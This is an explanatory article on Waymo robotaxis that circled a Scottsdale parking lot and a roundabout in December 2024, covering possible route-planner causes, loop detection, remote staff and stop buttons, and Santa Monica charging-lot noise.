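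The location is also uncertain. electrive's *Waymo robotaxi caught endlessly circling a roundabout* (2024) described a quiet residential area, and Newser noticed palm trees. Gizmodo placed the roundabout in Arizona and cited Jalopnik, but Jalopnik's article doesn't name a state. Phoenix and Los Angeles both have palm trees and had Waymo cars, so Arizona is only a reasonable guess.

Waymo confirmed to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pass Emergency Vehicle Review*, that the car had no passengers and that the company had "already addressed the issue by deploying a software update to its fleet". Waymo's statement is better evidence of a real fault than the clip, which shows only a few seconds of a car in a roundabout.

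The repair was surprisingly fast. All Global News' *Waymo Robotaxi Stuck in Roundabout Loop* (2024), a rewritten copy of TechCrunch's report, is dated 12 December, one day after the clip appeared. Waymo's updates usually take longer. The fix for collisions with gates took about seven weeks to reach every car, and even the urgent school-bus correction of 2025 took 12 days.

The clip may have been older than the post, since the reports give a date only for the post. Waymo may have found the fault through its own monitoring before the video spread. The repair may have been small enough to send out overnight, or "deploying" may have meant that the update was being sent to the cars but was not yet installed on all of them.

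### What the updates repaired

Waymo said it fixed the Scottsdale problem with an update too, telling Ars Technica that the "looping event" was "later addressed during a regularly scheduled software update". Fox Business called the update "subsequent", and Bacon reported that Waymo completed it after the event.

All Global News' *Waymo Robotaxi Loop* dates the update to early December, which could put it before Johns's ride rather than after. That page is a rewritten copy of TechCrunch's interview with Johns, *We talked to the guy who was stuck in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025), and the rewrite may have given the update the date of the ride. The other reports are closer to Waymo's own words and agree with one another.

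So the update came after 9 December and before Sunday 5 January, when a Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the glitch had been resolved. The phrase "regularly scheduled" doesn't establish whether Johns's ride prompted the fix. Waymo may have investigated the ride and added a correction to the next release, or the release may already have included one.

Ars Technica asked Waymo whether the update had changed the routing only at that location or had fixed a more general problem that could affect rides elsewhere, but Waymo did not answer. A local fix might have been a correction to the map of one parking lot, and a car could still get stuck in another lot with the same features. A general fix would change how the software handles those features everywhere.

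Waymo's first update to stop the honking apparently worked only inside the lot. The roundabout update went to the whole fleet, but it may also have worked only at that roundabout.

Waymo also had not confirmed whether the two loops were connected or how common such loops were, according to All Global News. The two fixes could have been the same update, but only if Waymo released it after Johns's ride on Monday and before its statement about the roundabout, which it made by Thursday. Waymo called the Scottsdale update "regularly scheduled", but the reports on the roundabout don't use that phrase. This hints at two separate updates, though spokespeople aren't always that precise.

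Two videos from one week are weak evidence of how often the cars loop. Waymo was providing about 150,000 paid rides a week at the time. If one ride in 100,000 had looped, it would have affected one or two passengers a week, most of whom would never have made the news. Loops by empty cars would be even easier to miss. Waymo probably has a better idea of the number, since an alert about the car's routing prompted its agent to contact Johns.

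### No published cause

The agent's "routing issue" is the closest anyone at Waymo has come to a public diagnosis. It came from a notification on her screen while the car was still circling, so it describes a symptom and perhaps the part of the system involved, but not why the car failed to leave the lot. The Los Angeles Times called the fault a "software glitch" in its summary of Waymo's email, and Road & Track called it a "software issue", which is no more specific.

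TechCrunch asked what logic had kept the car in the roundabout and how the engineers had corrected it, according to All Global News. Futurism reported that Waymo did not share the cause when asked. A month later, Gizmodo wrote that it was still unclear what had gone wrong on Johns's ride, and Johns's spokesperson told Ars Technica that he had not received an explanation.

A federal investigation was open at the time and might have revealed more. NHTSA had begun it in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing, possibly breaking traffic laws or showing other "unexpected behavior". Seventeen of the reports involved collisions.

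In the document opening its investigation, NHTSA described cars that hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cars that appeared to disobey traffic controls. Driving round a parking lot eight times is unexpected behaviour, but it was not the investigators' main concern. Neither of the looping cars is known to have hit anything, and circling a roundabout repeatedly is legal.

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. According to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025), the agency cited its analysis of the available data and two Waymo recalls, one after a car hit a utility pole and the other over collisions with gates and chains. Neither recall was about cars driving in circles, and Waymo's later recall reports and technical posts don't give a cause for the loops.

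Waymo has been more forthcoming about faults that led to a recall. On 11 December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt, but Waymo filed a recall report after consulting NHTSA. It announced in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it had updated the fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

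Waymo has not published the software version used on Johns's ride or the date of the repair. In contrast, the report that NHTSA published on the 2025 school-bus recall identifies the affected software by release date. It also includes a chronology, which starts on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

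## What can make a route planner drive in circles

Nobody outside Waymo can diagnose what was wrong with the two cars that circled in December 2024. However, robotics researchers have long studied robots that keep moving without getting anywhere, and a Waymo patent application from seven years earlier describes a car stuck in a traffic circle. These sources explain several ways a car can end up driving in circles, but they do not show that any of them made either car circle.

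### The cheapest way from here

Engineers call the score that a textbook route planner gives each lane segment its cost. It is usually a time in seconds, plus surcharges for anything they want the car to avoid. Write c(x) for the cost of driving along lane segment x, and g(x) for the lowest total cost from x to the destination. At the destination g is zero. For every other segment,

g(x) = c(x) + the smallest g among the segments that x leads to.

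The car drives to whichever next segment has the smallest g. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, calculates g for the whole map by starting at the destination and working backwards.

A route chosen this way never contains a loop. Every segment adds to the total that the planner minimizes, so removing a loop always lowers that total. A car with this kind of planner would circle a parking lot eight times only if it planned a sensible route, failed to follow it, and then planned again.

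A car can drive in circles because its route planner and motion planner are separate. *Dynamic routing for autonomous vehicles*, a Waymo patent (Fairfield and Herbach, 2018), describes a motion planner that can leave the route, for instance to get around a stopped vehicle. The motion planner makes a new plan several times a second, using the costs of the lane segments near the car. The patent does not show what Waymo's cars run, so the current software may work differently.

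Suppose the planner is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, and that it keeps no record of earlier attempts. When the car misses an exit, the planner sends it round to try again. If the car misses the exit again, it is back where it was, with the same map, costs and destination, so the planner makes the same choice. The car keeps circling until something outside the planner changes, such as a van moving out of the way or a person giving the car a new instruction.

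A route planner can repeat the same choice even though a real car never returns to exactly the same state. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a paper on planning for groups of robots, notes that a robot is in a new state if it returns to the same position facing another way. But if one option scores far better than the other, a few inches of difference in the car's position will not change which one scores better.

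### A roundabout with numbers

If a car misses its exit from a roundabout, driving another lap and then exiting might take 50 seconds, while leaving by a different exit and taking a detour might take 120. The planner picks the lap because its estimate assumes that the car will be able to take the exit next time. If the car never can, the planner picks the lap every time and the car keeps circling.

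The car needs some memory to get out. Add a penalty of 20 seconds to the exit for each time the car misses it. After the k-th miss, the lap costs 50 + 20k seconds:

| Missed exits | Lap without memory | Lap with penalty | Detour | Choice with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 120 | Lap |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 120 | Lap |
| 3 | 50 | 110 | 120 | Lap |
| 4 | 50 | 130 | 120 | Detour |

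The car makes three extra laps, which take about two and a half minutes, and then leaves by the other exit. With a penalty of 5 seconds, it would take the detour only after the 15th miss. With a penalty of 80 seconds, it would take the detour after the first miss, which wastes time if a cyclist only blocked the exit briefly.

Another approach is to have the planner account in advance for manoeuvres that might fail. *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jones, Haas-Heger and van den Berg, 2022) describes a planner of this kind, developed at Nuro, another self-driving company. It minimises the expected cost, averaged over the possible outcomes. The chance of completing a lane change within a length of road ℓ is modelled as 1 − exp(−αℓ), where α is the average number of successful lane changes per unit of length if the car tried constantly. If that average is one per 100 metres,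 the car has a 63% chance of changing lanes within 100 metres and an 86% chance within 200. The planner can then start the lane change early enough to make a missed exit unlikely, but not so early that a slow vehicle holds up the fast lane.

The same idea applies to the roundabout. Suppose each attempt to exit takes 50 seconds whether or not it works, and works with probability p. The car needs 1/p attempts on average, so leaving by that exit takes an average of 50/p seconds. That is about 56 seconds if p is 90%, and 100 seconds if p is 50%. If p is below about 42%, the detour is faster on average.

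This does not prevent the loop if the probability is wrong and never changes. After the first miss, a planner set to 90% calculates 56 seconds. It calculates the same figure after the tenth, by which point a person would have concluded that the exit was closed.

Jones and colleagues also had to handle lanes from which the car cannot reach its destination. These lanes have infinite cost, and because every lane change might fail, large parts of the map would have infinite expected cost too. The researchers solved this by adding a "forced" lane change, which always succeeds in the model but has a large extra cost. On a real road, the motion planner may still find no safe gap. The car then ends up somewhere the route planner had assumed it could not go, and it needs a new route from there.

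### The traffic circle in Waymo's patent

*Real-time lane change selection for autonomous vehicles* (Abrams and Dupre, 2022), a patent owned by Waymo, describes a car on the inner lane of a traffic circle that must move to the outer lane to leave. Austin Abrams and Guillaume Dupre applied for the patent on 5 December 2017, almost exactly seven years before the two loops.

The software places markers, called nodes, along each lane, for example every 5 metres or every 2 seconds of driving. A lane change is a pair of nodes, one in each lane, and the software gives each pair penalty points. In one example, a pair gets up to 5,000 points for a rushed lane change, 2,000 for crossing a solid white line, and another 2,000 for starting in an intersection. The software picks the pair with the lowest total.

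If traffic or a parked vehicle prevents the lane change, the car goes round again on the inner lane. If costs stay constant, the same pair is still the cheapest on the next lap, and the car "may get stuck in an infinite loop". Abrams and Dupre's remedy is the penalty from the worked example, which raises the cost of the pair that failed so that the car eventually tries to change lanes somewhere else. It may then leave by its planned exit, or take another exit and reroute.

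The penalty need not be permanent. Abrams and Dupre suggest about 20 minutes if a delivery or garbage truck was in the way, since it will soon move, and perhaps an hour for heavy traffic. For the traffic circle, where the difficulty is likely to last, they suggest there may be no time limit. In the worked example, a two-minute limit would keep the car circling forever. The car needs four penalties at once before it takes the detour, but a lap takes about 50 seconds, so only three would ever apply at the same time, and the lap with its penalties would never total more than 110 seconds.

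The penalty also applies to only one pair of nodes, not to the whole exit. This works well when one stretch of the lane is blocked, but less well when the exit itself is shut. Suppose a car has six possible places to change lanes, each counted as 50 seconds at first, and tries one per lap. With a 20-second penalty for each failure, it has to fail four times at every place, which takes 24 laps, before the detour counts as faster than all of them.

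In the patent, a car can also send the higher costs to nearby vehicles or the whole fleet. If the failed lane change is the only way to the destination, the software can treat the destination as unreachable. The car can then pull over, choose a new destination or ask for help.

So Waymo had identified this kind of loop, and a fix for it, long before December 2024. It may never have deployed the fix, or the fix may have been too slow or not covered parking lots. The two cars may also have circled for an unrelated reason.

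### What might have gone wrong

The few known facts do little to narrow down the causes. In Scottsdale there was a "routing issue" alert and a nearby pickup point, and Waymo fixed both faults by software update.

A map error at the exit is one possible cause. If the map shows an exit that is closed or does not exist, the planner keeps sending the car to it. This would affect any car that took the same route until somebody corrected the map. This explanation fits the word "routing", and it fits a parking lot, where an owner can close a gate or put out cones without telling anyone. It also fits the quick repair at the roundabout, because correcting one map entry should be a small job. But a lasting error in a busy place should have trapped many cars, and only one video came out of each place.

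The opposite map error is a real exit that is missing from the map or wrongly marked as forbidden. Its effect depends on how the planner treats a forbidden turn. According to Wazeopedia, the guide for Waze's volunteer map editors, the navigation app gives such turns a high penalty instead of ruling them out, so that drivers can still reach a street even if every turn into it is wrongly restricted. A planner with absolute bans would find no route in that situation and should report a failure, which is less likely to look like purposeful laps of a parking lot.

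Fairfield and Herbach describe software with "no-go" segments, which routes may never include, for instance because of construction or a map that is not detailed enough. The software also works backward from the destination to find every segment from which the car could not get there. It needs to do this only once per destination, so an error could last the whole trip, however often the car replanned.

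The second possible cause is a motion planner that keeps rejecting the exit. The route is correct, but the car detects something in the way, or judges the gap too narrow, and drives on. An earlier Waymo loop had a visible cause of roughly this type. A Waymo car carrying a passenger drove into a post-office parking lot in Venice, California, where the gate it was supposed to leave through was locked. It looped five times, according to Ettinger in *Waymo autonomous taxi gets trapped in a parking lot*. Remote staff could not get it to leave the way it had come in, so Waymo sent a driver.

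If a car circles because it keeps rejecting its exit, it should slow or hesitate at the same point on every lap, and the loop should end when the obstacle goes. If there was no real obstacle, another car might reject the exit as well. Nobody has reported a locked gate in Scottsdale or a blocked exit at the roundabout, so if this explanation is right, the car probably detected an obstacle that wasn't there or followed an overcautious rule. An ordinary update could fix either problem. The "routing issue" alert also fits this explanation, because a car that repeatedly leaves its route has a routing problem whatever the original cause.

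A third possibility is that the car recomputed its route too often. Suppose a parking lot has an east exit and a west exit, with one-way aisles between them. Leaving by the east exit takes 100 seconds and by the west exit 101. The car heads east, but a small change in the traffic estimate makes the west exit a second faster, so it turns. Then the estimate changes back. If this keeps happening, the car can spend a long time driving between the exits. Abrams and Dupre mention a milder version, in which a car jumps back and forth between lanes. They prevent it by giving even the easiest lane change a minimum penalty, for example 100 points. Similarly, a route planner could switch only if the new route saves at least, say, 10 seconds.

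Switching between routes like this would probably produce an irregular path, with the car turning one way and then the other. Johns described regular circles, which is some evidence against this explanation. In one-way aisles, though, the switching could still produce a regular loop if the estimate happened to change at the same corner on every lap.

The last possible cause is a pickup or destination point that the car cannot reach, perhaps because it is on the wrong side of a kerb or beside a lane where the car is not allowed to stop. The car drives past the nearest spot without stopping and comes round to try again. This would cause circling near the end of a journey, but Johns was at the start of his. It explains his case only if the software was still trying to reach the old pickup point after he got in, which is possible, but there is no evidence for it. It fits the roundabout case better,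 since an empty car may well be on its way to collect somebody, though nobody has established where that car was going.

A map error and a rejected exit fit both loops slightly better than the alternatives. They can also occur together, as in Venice, where a route led to a locked gate. Either would have needed a second fault to produce eight circles, because a car that properly recorded its failed attempts would have tried another way out.

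### Noticing a loop

Robotics researchers call this kind of failure a livelock. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning for Multiple Robots* (2016) defines it as a state in which robots can still move but "make no progress towards completing their goals". It differs from a deadlock, in which a robot has stopped and cannot start again.

A deadlock is much easier to detect than circling. *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2015), a Google patent from before the project became Waymo, describes a car that has slowed to a threshold speed or below without detecting a traffic signal. The software identifies a cause and starts a timer whose length depends on that cause. If the cause remains when the timer runs out, the car sends a signal that it is stuck. A car circling at a steady 10 miles an hour would not start the timer unless the threshold was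 unusually high.

Nav2, a common free navigation package for robots, has the same weakness. Its basic progress check, in *simple_progress_checker.cpp*, reports a failure if the robot has not moved more than half a metre within 10 seconds. Each time the robot moves that far, the timer restarts. A car going 10 miles an hour covers half a metre in about a ninth of a second, so it would keep passing the check even while circling. A second version, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, also counts a turn of half a radian, or about 29 degrees, as progress, and a car driving in circles makes such turns repeatedly.

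A better check would measure progress towards the destination. But *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that progress is hard to define because a robot sometimes has to move away from its goal to reach it. A car leaving a cul-de-sac does this. An alarm that went off whenever the distance to the destination increased would go off on many ordinary trips.

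*db-LaCAM* instead describes a planner that keeps a history of each robot's estimated cost to its goal. If the estimate repeatedly goes up, down and up again from one step to the next, the planner treats the robot as caught in a livelock and gives it a more varied set of motions to choose from. In the paper's example, two robots block each other because each one's best motion leads straight ahead, and they get free only if one of them moves sideways.

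A car on a circuit would need a slower version of this test, because its route cost to the destination rises and falls once per lap. The software could record the lowest cost reached so far and raise an alarm if the car does not beat it within a set time. It could also count how often the car has driven through the same segment on one trip. Three passes through the same parking-lot aisle would be suspicious, while two could result from a missed turn. A traffic jam or a long detour can also keep a car from making progress for several minutes, so a time limit could trigger a false alarm. A jam would not raise the count of repeated segments.

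Waymo evidently had a way to detect when a car was in trouble, but it has not disclosed what triggered the alert in Scottsdale or how many laps the car made before the alert.

### Getting out

Once the software has detected a loop, it has to try something different. Robots often work through a fixed list of actions, known as recovery behaviours. ROS Wiki's *move_base* describes the list for Nav2's predecessor. The robot first clears distant obstacles from its map, in case they are out of date, and turns on the spot to look again. If this fails, it clears more of the map and turns once more. If that also fails, it gives up and notifies the user.

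Turning on the spot would not help a car, but trying gentle remedies first and giving up at a definite point could. By default, these recovery behaviours begin when the software cannot find a valid plan. A planner stuck in a loop finds a valid plan on every lap, so they might never begin. The package also has an oscillation timer, which starts recovery if a robot does not move a set distance within a set time. A robot driving in a large enough circle keeps resetting this timer, so it does not start recovery either.

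*Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2021) takes a stricter approach, in which a robot stops if it finds that it cannot complete its task and moves again only once the task has become possible. The paper therefore claims that livelocks never occur. However, a robot may stop forever, so the paper suggests a maximum waiting time as a test for deadlock. If a robotaxi stopped this way, a simple stuck detector would detect it. Stopping is reasonable in a quiet parking lot, but a car that stops in the middle of a roundabout blocks everyone behind it, so another lap there is probably safer than an emergency halt. Before stopping, the car would need to find an exit and a place to pull over, and it may already have been failing to do that.

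The car can also ask a person at fleet response, who may see at once from the camera images that a gate is locked or that a supposed obstacle is a shadow. According to Waymo (2024), the Waymo Driver stays in control while it waits for an answer and continues to use its own information afterwards. Waymo also wrote that the Driver resolves the vast majority of unclear situations without help. Staying in control while waiting is sensible when the situation changes by itself, for example because a truck drives off. In a loop, nothing changes by itself, and a car that keeps following its own plan while it waits will do another lap.

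## Who could stop the circling car

While Johns's car was circling in Scottsdale, a rider support agent spoke to him over its speakers, and a few minutes later he was on his way to the airport. It is less clear whether she ended the loop, or what she, her colleagues and Johns could each do to stop it.

### The support call

The Los Angeles Times described Johns's video as showing his call to a customer service representative, and Carscoops and Face2Face Africa wrote that he had contacted support. Johns told Bacon that he hadn't, and that Waymo had noticed the problem and contacted him.

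The video supports Johns's account. The agent begins by telling him that she has received a notification about his car, which would be an odd way to answer a customer's call. Waymo's procedures also provide for calls to passengers. According to the passenger safety plan in *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), which Waymo filed with California's public utilities regulator, rider support contacts passengers when the car's diagnostics indicate a need, for instance if somebody hasn't fastened a seat belt.

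Johns told the agent that he had his seat belt on and couldn't get out, and asked whether someone had hacked the car. She asked him to open the Waymo app and go to "My Trip", but he cut her off and asked her to stop the car herself. Jason Torchinsky, who wrote about the video for The Autopian, suspects that she was about to have him press the Pull over button.

Johns was angriest about being sent to the app. "This problem is between you and the car, not my phone," he told Lake. He also asked whether Waymo would cover his flight if he missed it, and the agent seemed to dodge the question, perhaps because she had no authority to promise that. Her response made him think he was talking to a bot with a script. Waymo told Ars Technica that all its rider support staff are "trained human operators", but Johns was still unsure.

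Johns wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop, and whether he could control it from there, according to the Houston television station KTRK. Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or the gear shift.

### What ended the loop

Waymo credited its staff. It told Ars Technica that the agent had helped to initiate manoeuvres, and told Fox Business by email that the rider support team had stopped the car from circling. All Global News credited the app, reporting that Johns got the car under control by following the agent's instructions in it. KTRK reported that Johns had figured out a fix himself, which may be the same one.

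Torchinsky thinks the video shows the car being stopped remotely, only seconds after Johns asked. He objected to a report that the agent had seemed to struggle to stop the car. But Face2Face Africa reported that the video doesn't make clear how the problem was solved.

Torchinsky may be right about the stop, but the video is weak evidence of who caused it. The notices on the car's screens don't show who did, because a passenger who presses "Pull over" sees a similar notice. Torchinsky also wrote that Johns just got out of the car, but Waymo says the same car took him to the airport.

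The accounts may all be partly true. Rider support can make a car pull over by ending the trip, and Waymo's safety plan describes this procedure for a passenger who appears to be committing a crime. In May 2026, Waymo also halted a ride after its operations team learned of a planned protest, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short*.

The agent may have paused Johns's ride in a similar way, and he then resumed it in the app. Both could then fairly claim to have fixed the problem. This would also explain why the car didn't go back to circling, since pulling over gives the planner a new place to go and the car then plans its route from a different position. This is a guess, because neither Waymo nor Johns has described the sequence step by step.

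### Who can do what

The agent told Johns that she couldn't control the car, and then that she was trying to pull it over. This sounds contradictory, but it fits the way Waymo divides the work among its staff:

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rider support | Talk to the passenger, call 911, end the trip so that the car pulls over | Cannot steer or brake |
| Fleet response | Answer the car's questions, suggest a way round an obstruction | The car can reject the advice |
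| Event Response | Deal with collisions and police, and in rare cases move the car remotely | Very low speed, very short distance |
| Roadside assistance | Go to the car and arrange its retrieval | Has to get there first |
| Passenger | Press Pull over, change the destination, call support | The car chooses where to stop |

Ending a trip is an instruction to the Waymo Driver, which still chooses where to stop and drives there. So the agent told the truth when she said she couldn't control the car. But Johns wanted the car to stop and didn't care who steered it, so the agent's answer must have sounded as if she could do nothing.

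Fleet response, which Waymo now usually calls remote assistance, deals with the car, not the passenger. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. The car sends a request for help, often as a multiple-choice question, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. A human agent looks at the camera images and answers, and may help the car route away from an obstruction or make a multi-point turn.

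The software then checks the advice. For example, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, if an agent suggests a lane, the software checks whether the sensors detect obstacles there. It can accept the suggestion, request clarification, or reject it and stay in a safe state.

This arrangement can fail when a car is looping, because the car normally has to signal for help and may not detect that it is stuck. In Scottsdale, an alert did reach the agent whose job was to talk to the passenger.

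Other staff may have received it too. Under the safety plan, a trip interruption can go to rider support, fleet response, Event Response or several of them at once. Someone may have been looking through the car's cameras while the agent talked to Johns, and may have suggested a way out. That would fit Waymo's wording that she "did help initiate maneuvers", but Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

The plan is also imperfect evidence about this ride. It covers only California, and Waymo updated its description of these teams when it filed the plan, three months after Johns's trip.

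The passenger has the fewest options. According to an older version of Waymo's help page *In-car features*, riders may use the window controls and passenger screens but no other controls. They can also change the destination in the app during the ride. That might free a looping car, because a new destination can change which exit the planner selects.

It is unclear whether opening a door stops a moving Waymo. One reader of The Autopian commented that opening any door stops the car immediately, and another, who had never ridden in one, assumed the same. Waymo's advice about opening doors, in the safety plan, is for a car that has already pulled over, so it doesn't confirm the readers' claim, and testing it in a moving car could be dangerous.

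### The case for an emergency stop

Missy Cummings, a professor of autonomy and robotics at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told TechCrunch in January 2025 that the ride pointed to a wider problem. She argued that every robotic system needs an emergency stop that people can easily reach. She also wanted companies to be able to shut a car down remotely if someone has compromised it or the passenger is in danger.

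Cummings was surprised that the agent told Johns to use his phone in an urgent situation. She thought the agent should have directed him to a physical stop button. A phone may have no connection, and an app can be hard to use under stress.

If somebody had hacked the car, as Johns feared, the hacker might also have been able to disable a stop button on the screen, because such a button works only if the software behind it responds. A physical switch with its own connection to the brakes would avoid this problem. A remote shutdown is less reassuring, because a hacker who gained access to it might be able to stop many cars at once.

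Torchinsky replies that Johns already had a stop button. The app and the rear-seat screen both had a "Pull over" button, which Torchinsky believes would have done exactly what Johns wanted.

But Johns's spokesperson told Ars Technica that he was "not immediately aware" of the button and had no chance to use it before he was talking to the agent. According to All Global News, he also complained that the agent never told him about the button and that he couldn't find it. Waymo shows a safety video at the start of a rider's first trip. This was Johns's second trip, but his first had been very short.

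Torchinsky suspects the agent was leading the passenger to the button through the app. The same button should have been on the screen in front of him, so telling him to press it there would have been faster.

The button's existence is a weak answer to Cummings, because an emergency stop has to work for someone who has never read the help page. Johns works in technology and had his phone in his hand, and he still went around eight times. A reader of The Autopian asked people to imagine a blind passenger in the same car.

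Pull over also does less than an emergency stop. It is a request for the car to end the trip at a suitable place, which Waymo's software chooses based on parking laws, the rider's experience and congestion. A car that keeps circling might not reach that place unless the place is along its circuit.

The delay exists because an immediate halt can be dangerous. One reader of The Autopian wanted a big red physical button that stops the car at once, and another replied that panicky passengers shouldn't have one on freeways and bridges. A rough calculation supports the objection. With gentle braking, a car going 10 miles an hour stops in about 11 feet, less than its own length. At 65 miles an hour, the same braking takes about 470 feet and leaves the car stationary in a lane where other drivers are still going 65.

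Pulling over isn't always safer than stopping immediately, though. Torchinsky mentions the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman underneath it after a human driver had knocked her into its path. One reader defended the robotaxi because it had moved only 20 feet to get out of traffic, but an immediate stop would have been much better for the woman.

The objection to a sudden stop hardly applies in Johns's case, because the car was in a parking lot and probably moving slowly. With an obvious physical stop button, he could have ended the loop himself after a few laps, though he would still have needed the car to start again or another ride to the airport.

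Waymo could fit a button that stops the car at once at low speed in a parking lot but makes it pull over on a freeway. The car already tracks its speed and location, so the main difficulty would be deciding what the button should do on ordinary streets. A physical button that only calls for help would have been less useful, because Johns was already talking to support. Cruise's *Keeping our ridehail platform safe* describes a button of that kind, labelled HELP, in Cruise's cars.

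If Torchinsky has read the video correctly, some kind of remote stop apparently existed. The agent's mistake was perhaps to explain the app before pulling the car over. Johns might have been less dizzy if she had stopped the car first.

### Changes to the button and the remote staff

Waymo seems to have made the in-car Pull over button less obvious since January 2025. At that time, Waymo told riders on its help page to tap Pull over in the app or on the passenger screen. The newer version of *In-car features* puts the in-car option under "cabin preferences", along with temperature, legroom and audio.

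The wording of the California safety plans changed in the same direction. In March 2025, Waymo described the button as "conspicuously displayed" on the in-vehicle screen. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed that January, describes it only as "available during a ride". The change may be only editorial, and the 2026 plan still lists Pull over among the screen's main functions. The help page is better evidence because it gives riders directions for finding the button.

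Waymo has also added features that would have helped Johns. The January 2026 plan describes an on-screen prompt for passengers who urgently need support, and a tool that lets rider support arrange another Waymo when a trip is interrupted. Waymo does not always arrange a second car. Sam Schwartz, whose ride Waymo halted over the protest, told Business Insider that support had advised him to find another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". He walked back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances.

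Most of what Waymo disclosed in 2026 was about its remote staff, after senators asked about them at a committee hearing. The company has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, Futurism reported, for a fleet that then had about 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include Event Response staff, who all work in the United States, but apparently not rider support. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), some of the other agents work in the Philippines, which worried members of Congress.

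How much Waymo's remote workers drive the cars is in dispute. Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers support robotaxis in rare situations* reported that the cars can hand control to remote human drivers. Waymo denies this and published its own account, *Advice, not control* (2026).

The blogger Phil Koopman found the company's denials evasive. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* points out that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person performs part of it. A footnote in both versions of the safety plan gives him some support. It allows Event Response to move a car remotely "in very limited circumstances", for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. Waymo could reasonably reply that moving a car a few yards at a crawl is very different from driving it across town.

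The footnote describes a way for a remote worker to move the car directly, which matters for a looping car. But Waymo's example involves a freeway, and there is no evidence that anyone has used this method on a car circling in a parking lot.

### Passengers who could not redirect a car in 2026

Elliot Slade had a much more frightening ride than Johns. In May 2026, he and his fiancé were about five minutes into a trip to San Francisco on Highway 101 when their Waymo reached a construction zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). A highway patrol car followed, and someone in it shouted "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade said the couple had feared for their lives.

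ABC7 did not report whether Slade pressed "Pull over" or talked to support. It is also unclear what kind of stop would have been best. A sudden halt in the open lane before the cones could have caused a crash, but a few seconds later, inside the closed area, it might have protected workers further along. Waymo later let its remote staff do more to help in such zones, evidently because it thought they needed to.

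Other passengers need the car to keep moving, because stopping immediately could make things worse if the threat comes from someone outside. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* covers people who felt threatened during a ride. Waymo's spokesperson recommended calling 911 through the app or talking to rider support, and said riders can change their destination or add a stop at any time.

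A case from Santa Monica in August 2026 sounds closer to Johns's. According to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, a Waymo took the wrong route, its passengers could not override it, and they got out in the street. But this is an AI-generated summary on a site that collects reports of AI incidents, and "override" is ambiguous. The passengers may never have found the Pull over button, or they may have pressed it and disliked where the car stopped. If they pressed it and the car drove on, that would be a more serious failure than any known from the Scottsdale ride.

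## Night noise at the Santa Monica charging lots, 2025 and 2026

In Santa Monica, complaints about noise at Waymo's charging lots ended up in court. Neighbors of two lots say that beeping, humming and talking have disturbed their sleep since the lots opened. Most of the beeping comes from cars in reverse. The honking in San Francisco was an accident, so Waymo could stop it by changing its software. The beeping is harder to remove because US law requires electric cars to make a sound when they reverse.

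### Two lots on Broadway

The lots are at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, next to homes and apartment buildings. SMF Property Holdings owns them, and the charging company Voltera runs them. Waymo began using them in November 2024, according to court documents described in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026) dates the opening to January 2025. The court documents are probably right, though the lots may not have been busy until the new year.

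Waymo says the city issued permits in October 2023 for a charging facility that would serve a ride-hailing company's driverless fleet 24 hours a day, with some cleaning and light maintenance. But emails and documents obtained by the Los Angeles Times showed that until residents complained, officials didn't know Waymo would be charging 56 cars around the clock. An earlier report by the newspaper, quoted in Fox Business' *California residents enraged by driverless cars*, suggested that Waymo's arrival went unnoticed because it subleased the site from another company.

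### What the neighbours heard

Darius Boorn, who had lived on 14th Street for eight years, told city officials about a piercing bell like a fire alarm and loud electronic beeps. He blamed the charging stations for both, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo charging station is driving complaints from neighbors*. The beeps, at least, probably came from cars backing into or out of their bays.

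Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo hits deadline for ending overnight operations in Santa Monica* describes a letter of 19 November 2025 in which the city's lawyers listed the noises for Waymo. Neighbours had counted runs of 12, 24, 40 and 85 beeps at night. If a car beeps once a second, 85 beeps take almost a minute and a half. That is a long time to back into a parking space, so the neighbours may have heard several cars in a row, or one car that needed several attempts.

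The letter and other press reports describe these sounds:

| Sound | Likely source | What Waymo changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beeping | Cars in reverse | Made it quieter inside the lots |
| Whirring and humming | Moving cars and charging equipment | Kept cars below 10 mph in narrow alleys |
| Ticking, clicking and "swooshing" | Cars while charging | Shortened stays and limited charging capacity |
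| Clunking | Cars driving over manhole covers | Adjusted routes |
| Vacuuming and conversation | Staff on the lots | Banned vacuuming at night and told staff to keep their voices down |
| Car alarms | Cars on the lots | No reported change |

Honking is not on the list. Before these lots opened, Waymo had fixed the rule in San Francisco that made its cars honk at reversing cars, so the fix may have covered these lots too.

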